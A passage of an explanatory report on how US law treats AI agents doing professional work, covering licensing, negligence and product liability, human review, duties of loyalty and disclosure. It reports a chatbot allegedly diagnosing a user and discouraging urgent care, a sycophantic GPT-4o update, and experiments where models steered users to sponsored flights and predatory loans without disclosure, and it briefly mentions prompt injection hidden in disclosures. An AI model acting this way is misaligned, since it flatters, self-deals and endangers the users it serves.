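| A company is a consumer reporting agency | Yes, an intention to supply consumer reports |
| A hiring tool had a disparate impact | No |
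| A hiring company discriminated intentionally | Yes |
| A company wrongly induced a breach of contract | Yes, including knowledge of the contract |
| A company helped someone abuse court procedures | Yes |
| A company was negligent | No, only a lack of reasonable care |

OpenAI's argument about states of mind is therefore much stronger against the claims particular to Nippon Life's dispute than against the claim of unlicensed practice.

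### Licensing the software itself

Legislators could also let software hold a licence. The Healthy Technology Act of 2025 (H.R. 238), which Representative David Schweikert, an Arizona Republican, introduced, would do something close to this for prescriptions. It would treat an AI system as a practitioner who may prescribe drugs if a state had authorised it to do so and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorised it as a device. The bill doesn't appear to have left committee, and it will lapse in early January 2027 if Congress doesn't pass it by then.

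The bill combines the two systems of medical regulation but leaves each state to decide what to require. Eric Bressman, the doctor who commented on Utah's trial, and three colleagues developed the idea further in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2025. They proposed licensing clinical AI much as states license clinicians, with testing, supervised practice, a defined scope and continuing oversight.

An examination is the easiest part of licensing to imagine for software, which could take one far more often than a doctor can. But the result would cover only one version of a system that may change every month. A board could retest each version, though the company might train the system on similar questions, and a written test is a poor way to find rare mistakes with real patients.

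Supervised practice finds more of those mistakes, but slowly. If doctors check 250 cases and find no serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still, by a standard statistical rule, be as high as about 1.2%, or 1,200 patients per 100,000. Utah's first phase also covers 250 patients, and it was still running after seven months. If the company had replaced its model every month and the state had restarted the count each time, the phase might never have ended.

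The FDA has a partial solution for devices. A manufacturer can describe its planned updates in advance, along with how it will test each one, and the FDA can approve the plan. This works for a program that gets better at reading the same kind of eye photographs, but less well for a general model, because an update meant to improve its coding might also change what it tells patients about blood thinners.

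Discipline is harder to transfer to AI systems. When a board suspends a doctor, her patients can usually find another. If it suspends a system that renews prescriptions for two million people, they all need an alternative at once, so the board may hesitate even when it has good grounds. A company could also withdraw a system with a disciplinary record and apply for a licence for its successor under a new name, so the record would have to follow the company.

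Insurers have a similar difficulty because they set a doctor's premium partly from years of claims, and a new version of an AI system has no claims history. They might cover it anyway, but would probably want notice of major updates and a limit on how many patients one fault can affect.

This suggests that a useful licence would name a company, a version of the system and a responsible human. Garfield.Law's authorisation already covers two of these, the company and its solicitors. Whether a regulator can find out that the system has changed, and stop the system, matters more than whether the approval is called a licence.

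### A tax agent, changing one fact at a time

Most AI services involve several companies. One may train a general model, another may adapt it, and a third may offer it to the public. Ayres and Balkin compare these companies to firms that make a product together, each with duties that match its part. Tax work is a good example because American law regulates it by function. Anyone may prepare federal tax returns for pay without passing an exam, but whoever does so has certain duties and can face penalties for claims that have no reasonable basis.

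Suppose a developer licenses its model to a start-up for a fee based on use. The start-up builds an agent to prepare tax returns and applications for public benefits, and it charges customers $15 a month. A self-employed cleaner signs up. The law would most likely treat the start-up as the tax preparer, because it chose the work, designed the service and charges her for it. The developer is a supplier. The cleaner is the client, although she still has to sign the return and declare that it is true.

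Now the developer releases a version of the model for tax work, advertises it as a substitute for an accountant and takes 20% of the start-up's fees. It can no longer say that it sells a general component, and it may well be a preparer too. The start-up remains responsible even if the developer is also responsible.

If the start-up in the original example employed an accountant who read and signed every return, she would become the professional for the tax work, and the start-up would be her employer. If she read only one return in 50 and the software added her signature to the rest, it would be hard to call the unread returns her work.

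Suppose instead that there is no accountant and the cleaner adds an instruction. If she tells the agent that she drove 9,000 miles for work, she is supplying a fact and is responsible if it is false. If she tells it to "deduct all my petrol", including what she used on holiday, she is asking for a legal result. A human preparer could not simply obey. The start-up presents itself as knowing the rules, so it remains the preparer if its agent obeys. It has a stronger position if the agent explained the rule and refused, and she then invented business trips to get around the refusal.

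If the cleaner starts using the same account to do her friends' returns at $40 each, she becomes a preparer herself. The start-up probably remains a preparer too, unless its terms forbid paid work for others and it takes reasonable steps to notice when one customer has filed 30 returns.

The answer can be different for the benefits side of the service. Filling in an application with the cleaner's own answers is close to clerical work. If the state refuses her claim and the agent drafts her appeal, the agent is applying the law to her case, and in many states the start-up would risk practising law without a licence. An accountant's signature would not reduce that risk, because the accountant's qualification covers tax.

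Suppose, finally, that the start-up closes and the cleaner takes the same questions to the developer's own chatbot. The model and its answers might be identical, but the developer is now also the deployer, so it can no longer give its best reply, that another company stood between it and the cleaner.

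## Who answers for errors

The company or person behind an AI agent's work isn't liable for every mistake the agent makes. Under American law, liability usually depends on whether the professional took reasonable care. A careful doctor can miss a tumour, and a careful adviser can recommend a fund that then loses half its value, without owing anyone damages.

### What each profession owes

| Field | What the professional owes | Who can usually act on an error |
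|---|---|---|
| Consumer reporting | "Reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy" | The person in the report, and regulators |
| Investment advice | Advice in the client's best interest, after reasonable inquiry into the client and the investment | The SEC, and clients under state law |
| Law | The knowledge, skill, thoroughness and preparation that the work reasonably needs | The client, the court and the state bar |
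| Medicine | The care a reasonably competent doctor would give in the same circumstances | The patient and the state medical board |

The FCRA applies to procedures, though its wording sounds the strictest. If a consumer reporting agency attributes somebody else's conviction to a job applicant, the applicant has to show both that the report was wrong and that the agency's procedures were unreasonable. Matching people by name alone is risky. TransUnion, a credit bureau, compared consumers' first and last names with a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals, and told a car dealer that Sergio Ramirez was a potential match. A jury found that the company had wilfully broken the Act.

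Liability can also depend on how a report is worded. In *Erickson v. First Advantage* (2020), a man applied to coach Little League baseball, and a background-check company told the league that a registered sex offender shared his name. The offender was his father. The company had matched only the name, but it said so and told the league to check further. The Eleventh Circuit held that the report was neither inaccurate nor misleading. An AI agent that reports a match as unconfirmed therefore carries less legal risk, at least in that court, than one that writes "the applicant has a conviction".

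The duty to handle disputes comes closer to guaranteeing a result. When someone disputes an entry, the agency must reinvestigate free of charge, usually within 30 days, and correct or delete whatever is wrong or impossible to verify. An agent that searches the web needs to save what it finds, because the page may change before the entry is disputed. Getting the same answer from the model again does not verify the entry. An inference with no single source, such as a low score for "persistence", is even harder to dispute.

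In the other fields, an error also has to cause a loss. A client who sues her lawyer for malpractice over a lost case must usually prove that she would otherwise have won, so a lawyer who cites invented cases in a hopeless appeal may pay a fine but no damages. Under a 1979 Supreme Court decision, investors can use the Advisers Act to cancel an advisory contract and get their fees back, but they have to rely on state law to recover their investment losses.

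### Reasonable care when an agent does the work

None of these duties mentions AI, and lawyers who advise investment firms expect regulators to apply the existing standards. Proskauer's *Risk #3* (2026) predicts that SEC examiners will ask whether an adviser understood, tested and supervised its tool. Staff should be able to explain what the tool does, beyond saying "the model likes this stock", and recognise when to override it.

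In Law360 (2026), Theodore Edwards suggests that firms test investment tools on past data before relying on them and monitor them afterwards. If a tool fails, the firm should identify the affected clients, correct the problem and record what it did. The Advisers Act already requires firms to keep many records for five years. For riskier uses, Edwards suggests that they also save the prompts and earlier drafts behind an AI's output.

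The SEC has punished firms for neglecting their models. In January 2025 it settled with the fund manager Two Sigma, which had discovered in 2019 that employees could change its trading models without approval but didn't fix the problem until 2023. One employee's unauthorised changes cost some clients money. The firm repaid clients $165 million and paid $90 million in penalties. The SEC faulted the firm for leaving a known weakness in place, not for bad predictions by its models.

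An adviser also needs a reason for each recommendation. Debevoise's *Agentic AI in Retail Investing* (2025) warns that a firm must be able to identify what information led to a recommendation and what alternatives were available. A language model can always write a plausible reason for recommending a fund, but that reason may not reflect how it chose the fund. The adviser therefore has to check that the reason holds, for instance by comparing the fund's fees with those of similar funds.

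The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 and guidance from several states require lawyers to understand what generative AI can and can't do before using it for clients. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) argues that this guidance has largely removed the excuse, common in early cases, that a lawyer didn't know AI could invent a citation. Under federal rules, a lawyer who signs a court paper also certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry, so she can't leave reading it to the agent that wrote it.

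The medical standard is less settled because it depends on what competent doctors do, and doctors are still forming their habits with AI. A doctor may be negligent for following a wrong recommendation without thinking and, in time, may also be negligent for ignoring a good system. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast, although most tug owners didn't supply radios either.

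### How often reviewers catch mistakes

Much of this advice relies on a human to catch the agent's errors. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested how well this works with 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries. Each physician answered 16 written questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. The AI used Meta's Llama 4 Scout, an open model from 2025.

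With the AI's help, doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% across 736 decisions. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. But in the 48 cases where the doctor was right and the AI was wrong, the doctor kept the right answer only 64.6% of the time. Doctors who thought none of the AI's sources supported its wrong answer kept their own in 23 of 25 cases, while those who thought a source did support it kept theirs in only 8 of 23.

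These last groups are small. The experiment also didn't assign convincing citations at random, so the questions with persuasive sources may have been harder. But every doctor had committed to an answer before seeing the AI's. Someone who approves an agent's drafts usually starts with the draft and has no answer of their own to defend, so they might catch fewer errors than these doctors did.

An older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews, found a larger effect. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, very experienced readers' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, and inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Experience helped, but even licensed readers with long careers were not a reliable check on wrong suggestions. The suggestions were wrong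 in 12 of the last 40 cases, far more often than anyone would accept from a real product, so the figures don't translate directly to a clinic.

Asking the AI to explain its advice may not solve this. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a randomised study in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate even when it came with visual explanations. In another study, a language model's explanations made doctors more likely to agree with a diagnosis, although some contained significant errors. A rule that requires reasons can therefore backfire if reviewers don't check them.

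*AI Consilium* also cites a 2026 trial in which doctors working with AI diagnosed better than doctors with conventional resources, but not clearly better than the AI alone. If that holds more widely, the case for human review will depend less on average accuracy and more on catching particular kinds of error and keeping someone accountable. These experiments all involved medical questions. Checking is easier for lawyers in one respect, because they can look up whether a cited case exists.

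### One reviewer and 500 outputs

Suppose a nurse has to approve 500 AI-written replies to patients in an eight-hour day, and ten of them (2%) contain a serious error. She has about 58 seconds for each reply. If she catches errors as often as Chanda's doctors resisted wrong advice, she will stop six or seven of the ten and send out the other three or four. She would probably catch fewer, because she can't work out her own answer first in under a minute.

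She could instead closely read 25 replies chosen at random each day. She would have about a 40% chance of seeing at least one of that day's ten errors, and a better than 90% chance of seeing one within five days. This is a good way to discover that the agent has a fault, but it doesn't protect the other 475 patients each day, who receive replies that nobody has read.

A company can test whether its reviewers are attentive by planting errors in the work they check. Airport security systems do this by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of ordinary bags and recording how many the screeners notice. If the nurse approves most of the planted errors, her signature is poor evidence of reasonable care, however many replies she has signed, but the company has a real defence if she catches nearly all of them.

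Human review is harder in trading because delay costs money. Debevoise notes that other investors using AI may act on an opportunity before a person has finished checking the AI's recommendation. A firm can keep the review and lose some of those trades, or set limits in advance on what the agent may buy and how much. Limits are usually the more honest choice, because a person who approves each trade in two seconds isn't really reviewing it.

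### What accuracy tests measure

Developers replace their models faster than researchers publish tests of them, so even recently published results tend to describe older systems. Chanda and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, on dermatology questions. It answered 92.7% of 2,207 multiple-choice questions correctly, and 93.0% when it could search medical sources. On 437 open-ended questions, written from case reports that appeared after its training, it scored 77.1% without search and 80.5% with it.

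The researchers left out more than half of their questions because the search system hadn't found enough evidence to answer them, and the omitted questions may have been harder. OpenAI has since released several stronger models, so the scores shouldn't be treated as today's error rate. They show how much a result can depend on the test. The scores come from clearly written cases, whereas a real patient may leave out an important symptom.

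*Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Meta AI and Perplexity's Sonar on 60 contract problems under Indian law. The problems involved a legal change that made courts more likely to order someone to carry out a contract. All three systems gave wrong answers with near-maximum confidence, possibly because their training data contained so many decisions under the old rule. GPT-5.2 is out of date, but any model can miss a recent change in the law unless it looks up the current law.

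Financial advice is harder to grade because a good recommendation can lose money. Debevoise describes a Reddit user who let ChatGPT manage a portfolio of very small companies. The portfolio was at one point nearly 30% ahead of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, but was about 24% behind after 12 weeks and about 35% behind by late October 2025. In another experiment, shares that ChatGPT picked gained nearly 42% in two years. Neither result is much evidence of whether the advice would have suited a particular client. A more useful test would check whether the model asked about the client's debts, compared fees and took into account that the client needed the money next year.

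A high score isn't a defence in an individual case. A doctor who diagnoses 93% of her patients correctly can still be negligent towards a patient she misdiagnoses. But a company that knows its agent often gets a certain type of question wrong, and lets it keep answering such questions, will struggle to defend its procedures as reasonable.

### What 50,000 applicants could recover

Suppose a company screens 50,000 job applicants with an AI agent, and a court holds that the company is a consumer reporting agency that broke the FCRA. If the violation was wilful, each applicant can recover either their actual losses or between $100 and $1,000 without proving any loss. If all 50,000 recovered the second amount, the total would be between $5 million and $50 million, before punitive damages and lawyers' fees.

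The company would probably pay much less. The applicants have to prove that it acted wilfully. In *Safeco v. Burr* (2007), the Supreme Court held that recklessness counts as wilful, but following a reasonable though mistaken reading of the Act does not. Courts still disagree about when the Act covers software companies, so the company could argue that it reasonably believed it wasn't an agency. If it was merely negligent, the applicants can recover only their actual losses and legal fees.

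Second, people can sue in federal court only if they have suffered a concrete harm. The jury in Ramirez's case awarded about $7,300 each to 8,185 people, roughly $60 million in total. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), the Supreme Court held that only the 1,853 people whose reports TransUnion had sent to businesses could sue over the false matches. Nobody outside the company had seen the misleading information in the others' files.

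In the hypothetical, every report went to an employer, but most were presumably accurate. If 4% contained a damaging error, 2,000 people would have a claim like Ramirez's, and their statutory damages would total between $200,000 and $2 million. The other 48,000 might complain that they never received a required notice, but they would need to show how that harmed them. State courts set their own rules on who can sue, though a California appeals court imposed a similar requirement in FCRA cases in 2022.

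Arbitration clauses and the difficulty of suing as a group could reduce the total further. An applicant who lost a $60,000 job might do better by claiming her actual losses, but she would have to prove that she lost the job because of the error. That could be difficult if the employer also had a stronger candidate.

### Suing over a chatbot's health advice

When no licensing or reporting duty applies, an injured person can still sue for negligence or product liability. Scott Winters, a 55-year-old Florida pastor, sued on both grounds in July 2026. The account below comes from Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026), and no court has made findings on it.

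Winters began using ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, in June 2024. He had bowel and pelvic problems that he felt doctors had dismissed. At first the chatbot answered general questions and advised him to see a professional. Over time its disclaimers became rarer, and it interpreted his test results, diagnosed a nervous system disorder and wrote him a treatment plan. It told him to stay in his recliner and said his dizzy spells wouldn't be serious until he had at least eight to ten more.

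When he mentioned tenderness in his groin, it replied that this was probably "not something dangerous". On 13 July 2025, blood clots in both lungs nearly killed him. His doctors thought his lack of movement had probably caused them.

ARY News' *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026) reports OpenAI's response that ChatGPT is not a doctor and that blaming a person's medical decisions entirely on chatbots oversimplifies them. OpenAI had retired GPT-4o in February 2026, which weakens Winters's request for an order to withdraw the model but doesn't affect his claim for damages.

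To prove negligence, Winters has to show that OpenAI owed him reasonable care, that it failed to take that care, and that this failure caused his injury. In a different lawsuit, over a mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI is contesting whether it owed a duty of care. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's argument that it couldn't have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn. Winters has an easier case for a duty because he was the user and had described his symptoms to the chatbot. Causation may be harder to prove because he also chose not to see a doctor. A California jury can reduce damages for a plaintiff's own carelessness.

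Product liability can apply even if the manufacturer was careful. In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if the design's risks outweigh its benefits. Winters says ordinary users wouldn't expect a chatbot to discourage them from getting urgent care. OpenAI can point to the notice under its chats that ChatGPT can make mistakes, but a jury might think a general notice does little to warn users about a treatment plan.

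OpenAI could also argue that advice isn't a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people ate poisonous mushrooms after relying on a mushroom encyclopedia, and both needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that the ideas in a book aren't a product and that the publisher had no duty to check them. But it suggested that software might be different if it fails to work as designed.

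Winters's lawyers therefore focus on the design of ChatGPT, including its memory of earlier chats, its flattering tone and its weak safeguards in emergencies. In the Character.AI case in 2025, Judge Conway similarly let product claims proceed over the app's defects but not over the ideas its characters expressed. Defects and ideas are hard to separate when the alleged defect is that the product gives bad advice.

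Product liability is much less useful for legal and financial errors because it generally covers injuries and damaged property, not purely financial losses. A user whose agent picked a bad fund or missed a filing deadline would need another claim, such as negligent misrepresentation.

Winters's case doesn't appear to have produced a ruling by early December 2026. In February, before Winters sued, a San Francisco judge grouped 12 other lawsuits over ChatGPT and paused them until they had a judge to manage them, according to the Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). Winters's case may join them. In April a federal judge let a separate wrongful-death suit go ahead without waiting for the state cases, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026).

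### Whether an unlicensed system should meet the professional's standard

Winters also tries to use the licensing laws to prove negligence. California presumes that a defendant was negligent if it broke a statute and caused the kind of harm the statute is meant to prevent, to someone it is meant to protect. He cites the state's ban on unlicensed medicine and AB 489, which covers AI that implies a health care licence. AB 489 took effect more than five months after his embolism, so it is unlikely to help him. The older ban helps only if OpenAI was practising medicine.

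Courts have long disagreed about whether breaking a licensing law shows carelessness. In *Brown v. Shyne* (1926), a woman said that treatment by an unlicensed chiropractor had paralysed her. New York's highest court held that the missing licence didn't prove he had treated her badly. But because he had offered treatment, he had to show the same skill and care as people who offered it lawfully. New York's legislature later made unlicensed medical practice evidence of negligence in itself.

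*Brown* suggests a sensible rule for AI, because companies couldn't lower the standard of care they owe by avoiding licensing. These companies sell subscriptions and read laboratory results for millions of people, so it would be odd to hold them only to the standard of a well-meaning friend.

OpenAI's best reply is that people can offer help while admitting they lack professional skill. American courts often accept this defense from human helpers, and OpenAI says publicly that ChatGPT is not a doctor. The reply works for a chatbot that explains what a test measures and sends the user to a clinic, but it is weaker for one that diagnoses the user, writes a treatment plan and says there is no need for a clinic.

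A full professional standard also has drawbacks. A doctor can examine a patient and order a scan, and a company whose chatbot had to match those results might make it refuse all health questions. It would be fairer to compare the chatbot with a professional who has the same limited information, such as a nurse on a telephone advice line. She can't examine the caller either, but she knows when to send him to hospital. If a man told her that he had barely moved for weeks and had a new pain in his groin, she would probably suspect a blood clot.

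## Loyalty to the client and what must be disclosed

A professional can act carefully and still breach the duty of loyalty, which requires putting the client's interest first when it differs from the professional's own. Suppose two funds suit a client equally well and cost the same, and an investment adviser recommends the one whose manager pays the adviser $50. The advice is sound and the client loses nothing, but the adviser has breached the duty if it didn't disclose the payment.

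### Who is owed loyalty

Advisers and lawyers owe their clients full loyalty. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer with a conflict of interest generally needs the client's informed consent, confirmed in writing. The rules prohibit some conflicts even with consent, such as representing both sides of one lawsuit. An AI company that isn't a law firm faces no such rule, so its chatbot can draft both a landlord's complaint and the tenant's answer to it.

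Doctors owe patients a limited duty of loyalty. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), a doctor had used a leukaemia patient's cells to develop a commercially valuable cell line without telling him. The California Supreme Court held that doctors must disclose personal research or financial interests that might affect their medical judgement. But a surgeon who earns more by operating than by waiting doesn't usually have to disclose this. Federal law bans some other incentives outright, including payments for referring patients whose care a federal programme covers.

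A consumer reporting agency owes no loyalty to the person in its report. Its customer is the lender, employer or landlord, and it may sell an accurate report even if that leads a landlord to reject the person. It owes that person accuracy, access to the file and, in some cases, notice. An AI agent that ranks a job applicant last for an employer is therefore not disloyal to the applicant.

### How an agent becomes disloyal

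An AI agent can be disloyal without anyone intending it. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI said it had trained the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People like to hear that they are right, so the model learned to tell them so. Flattery may bring users back, which benefits the company, but it doesn't help someone who is wrong about a medicine.

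A model can also favour its developer's products. Free Systems' *The Quiet Bundling* let coding agents choose which company's AI tools to build into a program. Anthropic's Claude chose Anthropic's more than 80% of the time, and OpenAI's Codex chose OpenAI's almost every time. When the researchers told the agents that the other company's product was better, Codex mostly switched but Claude did not. The developer earns the fees and the customer may get the worse product, even if the cause is innocent, such as each model recalling its own developer's documentation best.

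Fees and advertising are more familiar sources of conflict. The company behind Coinbase Advisor, for example, may share in its affiliates' trading revenue. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in January 2026, and within six weeks they were reportedly earning money at an annual rate of about $100 million (Maier, Sopa and colleagues, *Just Ask for a Table*, 2026).

### Experiments on sponsored recommendations

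*Ads in AI Chatbots?* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models as assistants on a flight-booking site. The system prompt (the deployer's standing instructions) encouraged but didn't require the model to favour certain airlines that paid the site a commission. When a user asked for a flight, the model could recommend a cheap one or a sponsored one that cost about twice as much. The researchers ran 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning setting and type of user.

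Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast, 50% for GPT-5.1, 37% for Gemini 3 Pro and 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus. On average, the models recommended it 64.1% of the time to users who seemed well off and 48.6% of the time to users who seemed poor. When a user asked to book with a named airline that wasn't a sponsor, GPT-5.1 brought up a sponsored alternative about nine times in ten. GPT-5.1 did not disclose the sponsorship in 89% of cases, and Claude 4.5 Opus did not in 98%. Their developers have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

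*ChatGPT, Grok And Other AI Travel Agents Picked $1,500 Sponsored Flights*, an article on the travel site View from the Wing, objects that the models simply did what the prompt suggested, that the cheapest flight isn't always the best one, and that a richer traveller might prefer a more expensive airline. The first point is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the models favour advertisers on their own initiative, but a client's adviser isn't supposed to follow a third party's suggestions at the client's expense, and most of these models did so after a hint that the user never saw. A preference for better airlines also can't explain another of the tests, in which GPT-5.1 recommended predatory loans 71% of the time when they were relevant to a user's request.

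Maier and colleagues repeated the flight test on ten open models and two older OpenAI models. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time and the OpenAI models 53.0%. In a separate test, they instructed the models in the prompt to promote payday lenders, and the user described being in financial distress. The two OpenAI models promoted a lender in all 200 trials.

The researchers also found an easy defence: users can first ask for a neutral comparison table. When they did, sponsored recommendations fell to 1.0% for the open models and to zero for OpenAI's. However, users have to suspect a conflict before they think of asking. The exact rates also warrant some caution. In the team's first attempt, the flight test showed a sponsored rate of only 4.7%, because the AI model grading the answers kept running out of space before giving a verdict.

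Both studies used simulated users, but *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) describes two experiments in which Salvi and colleagues had 2,012 real people choose e-books. Some of the books were randomly marked as sponsored, and people chose these much more often when a chatbot actively persuaded them than when the books were placed in ordinary search results. But when the researchers offered $1 in place of the chosen book, people persuaded by the chatbot were not significantly less likely to keep theirs. Hidden persuasion changed what people chose, but there is less evidence that it left them worse off. For an investment adviser, the lack of proven harm wouldn't matter, because the SEC can act on an undisclosed conflict without proving a loss.

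### The SEC's interpretation and the rule it withdrew

In 2019 the SEC interpreted the duty of loyalty under the Advisers Act to mean that an adviser may not put its own interest ahead of its client's. The adviser must either eliminate a conflict or disclose it clearly enough for the client to give informed consent. An adviser that already has a conflict can't say only that it "may" have one. The client can agree to a narrower service, such as advice on a single account, but can't waive the duty altogether.

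The interpretation covers interests that influence an adviser consciously or unconsciously, so it should also cover a registered adviser whose model has learned to favour the firm's own funds. But a firm can disclose only the conflicts it knows about, and it may never have tested the model for this one.

A rule that the SEC proposed in July 2023 would have made firms look. It applied to brokers and to advisers that were registered or had to be. It covered their use of any technology that predicts, guides or directs investors' behaviour, if they used it in dealing with investors. A firm would have had to:

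1. evaluate whether the technology took the firm's own interest into account
2. determine whether that put the firm's interest ahead of investors'
3. if so, eliminate the conflict or neutralise its effect

Under the proposal, disclosing a conflict would not have been enough. For example, an adviser's model might learn that evening notifications make customers trade more, when the firm earns money on each trade. The 2019 interpretation would let the firm keep the notifications if it explained the conflict properly and customers consented. The proposal would have required the firm to stop the model from optimizing for trading revenue, or to offset the effect.

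Critics said the definition was broad enough to cover a spreadsheet and that the proposal abandoned decades of reliance on disclosure. The SEC withdrew the proposal in June 2025. A narrower rule, limited to models that learn from customers' behaviour, would have answered the first objection. The second objection is weaker for AI, because a customer can hardly consent to an influence that the firm hasn't identified.

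### A federal bill on loyal agents

U.S. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (S. 5051) on 21 July 2026. The Senate referred it to its Commerce Committee, and it doesn't appear to have moved since. Like the other federal bills, it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

Under the June discussion draft of the *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (Warner, 2026), an agent may not benefit itself to the user's detriment, cause reasonably foreseeable harm, or act against the user's instructions or reasonable expectations. The draft also requires the agent to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person and keep records that the user can see. The agent may use the user's data only for the task, and never for advertising. Its provider must take reasonable measures to ensure that it complies. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes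 much the same duties in the bill as introduced.

No contract, terms of service or "form of user consent" could waive these duties. The draft is stricter here than the law on investment advisers, who can keep a commission if the client gives informed consent. Providers would have to register with the FTC, which could remove them from the register. The FTC would count each affected user as a separate violation when setting fines.

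The duties cover less than the bill's name suggests. They apply only to agents that a user authorises to act on a large online platform, defined as one with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers. They would not cover a chatbot that only recommends a fund, or an agent that trades solely through a broker with 20 million customers. The draft also forbids benefits to the "agent", which it defines as software, although any money would go to the provider. A court would probably read the ban to include the provider, but Congress could easily make that explicit in the text.

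#### The case for the duties

The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act* (2026) argues that an agent with access to someone's email, shopping accounts and credit cards must behave in a "fiduciary-like" way. A policy brief from Stanford HAI, a university institute for AI research, goes further and would treat both developers and deployers of agents as fiduciaries, especially where the stakes are high. According to Forkast, the brief argues that disclosure fails to protect users because they often can't see an agent's conflicts. The flight experiments support this, since the models usually didn't mention the sponsorship.

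The Open Markets Institute's *Who Do AI Agents Work For?* announces a report that would give lawmakers a choice between requiring agents to work for their users and making sure users understand when an agent is working for a company. Disclosure preserves more business models. It suits a shop's own assistant, which nobody expects to recommend a competitor, better than an agent that has the user's credit card.

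#### The objections

Goodman (2026), in *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation*, supports the bill's aims but doubts that anyone can yet verify an agent's loyalty, partly because there is no reliable record of why a model did something. Users also want several things at once, such as a low price, good quality and an ethical supplier, so an honest mistake about their priorities can look just like self-dealing. Goodman also worries about giving more power to the FTC, which became less independent in 2026 when the Supreme Court upheld the president's power to fire its commissioners.

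Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the duties could strain companies that depend on targeted advertising. People who can't afford a subscription might then lose a free agent. The firm also notes that the bill doesn't specify who bears the loss when an agent misunderstands a request. For example, someone who asks for "a good hotel in New York" could be charged much more than they expected.

The Capitol Forum's *An Old Fix for a New Kind of Salesman* argues that if companies can't ensure that their agents act in good faith, that is a reason not to deploy them. This goes too far, because clients can't directly check a human adviser's motives either. The law deals with that by controlling how advisers are paid. A regulator could similarly check who pays an agent's provider and what instructions the provider gave the model.

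Regulators could also test how agents behave. Loyal Agents' *Loyal Agent Evals* puts agents through 47 scenarios and checks, for instance, whether a vendor's payment influenced the agent's choice. Although such tests would miss conflicts that nobody thought to include, they would catch crude ones like those in the flight experiments.

### Four kinds of disclosure

A company or professional may have to disclose more than conflicts of interest. The table gives the usual American position, except where it names the EU.

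| What they must disclose | Who owes it | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| A conflict of interest | Advisers and lawyers, and doctors in part | The client or patient | Before the client or patient decides |
| That AI is involved | Chatbot providers in the EU, and some professionals and clinics in US states | The person dealing with the AI | At the start of the conversation, or with the message |
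| The system's limits | The professional who uses it, or the maker of a medical device | The client, patient or other user | Before that person relies on it |
| An adverse decision and its source | The employer, lender or landlord that used a consumer report | The person it turned down | After the decision, and for jobs beforehand too |

These disclosures don't replace one another. A notice that a travel assistant is an AI doesn't tell the user which airline pays for recommendations.

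**AI involvement.** Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies to design chatbots so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious. California requires clinics to label AI-written messages about a patient's health and explain how to reach a human. The label isn't required if a licensed professional has read the message first, but a nurse with 500 messages can't read each one as carefully as this exemption assumes. In Utah, licensed professionals must disclose their use of generative AI in certain high-risk interactions. More rules may follow. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills this year.

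In 2017 the SEC's staff suggested that robo-advisers explain the assumptions and limitations of their algorithms. A useful notice might say that the program ignores savings the client holds elsewhere. The warning "AI can make mistakes" is true of every system, so it gives the reader little help with a particular answer. The American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 says that lawyers must tell clients about their use of AI if a client asks, or if its output will influence a significant decision in the case.

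**Adverse decisions.** The FCRA sets out the most detailed procedure. An employer that wants a consumer report on an applicant must first tell her in a separate document and get her written permission. Before it rejects her because of the report, it must give her a copy and a summary of her rights. Afterwards it must identify the agency that supplied the report, state that the agency didn't make the decision, and tell her that she can get a free copy and dispute mistakes. Lenders and landlords only have to give the notice that follows the decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act also requires lenders to give or offer the main reasons for a refusal, and "your score was too low" isn't specific enough.

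The FCRA notices are required only when there is a consumer report. When the bakery owner's own AI agent searches the web for an applicant, there probably isn't one, so the owner owes her no notice under the Act. If the agent confuses her with a convicted thief of the same name, she may never find out why she didn't get the job. If the bakery had bought the same information from a background-check company, it would have had to give her a copy of the report containing the mistake.

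### When another agent reads the disclosure

Disclosure has always had limited effect because few people read it. An AI agent can read a 60-page brochure in seconds and compare the fees of 40 advisers. It could also ask another company's agent for a neutral comparison every time, which few humans would remember to do. Asking for one worked well in the flight experiment.

It is less certain that the agent will then make good use of a disclosure. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) found that AI shopping agents responded differently to "sponsored" labels and to a platform's endorsements, according to the summary in *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel*. A platform might therefore try to present a paid placement as an endorsement. Sellers can also hide instructions to the agent in a web page (prompt injection), and the small print of a disclosure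 would be a convenient place for them.

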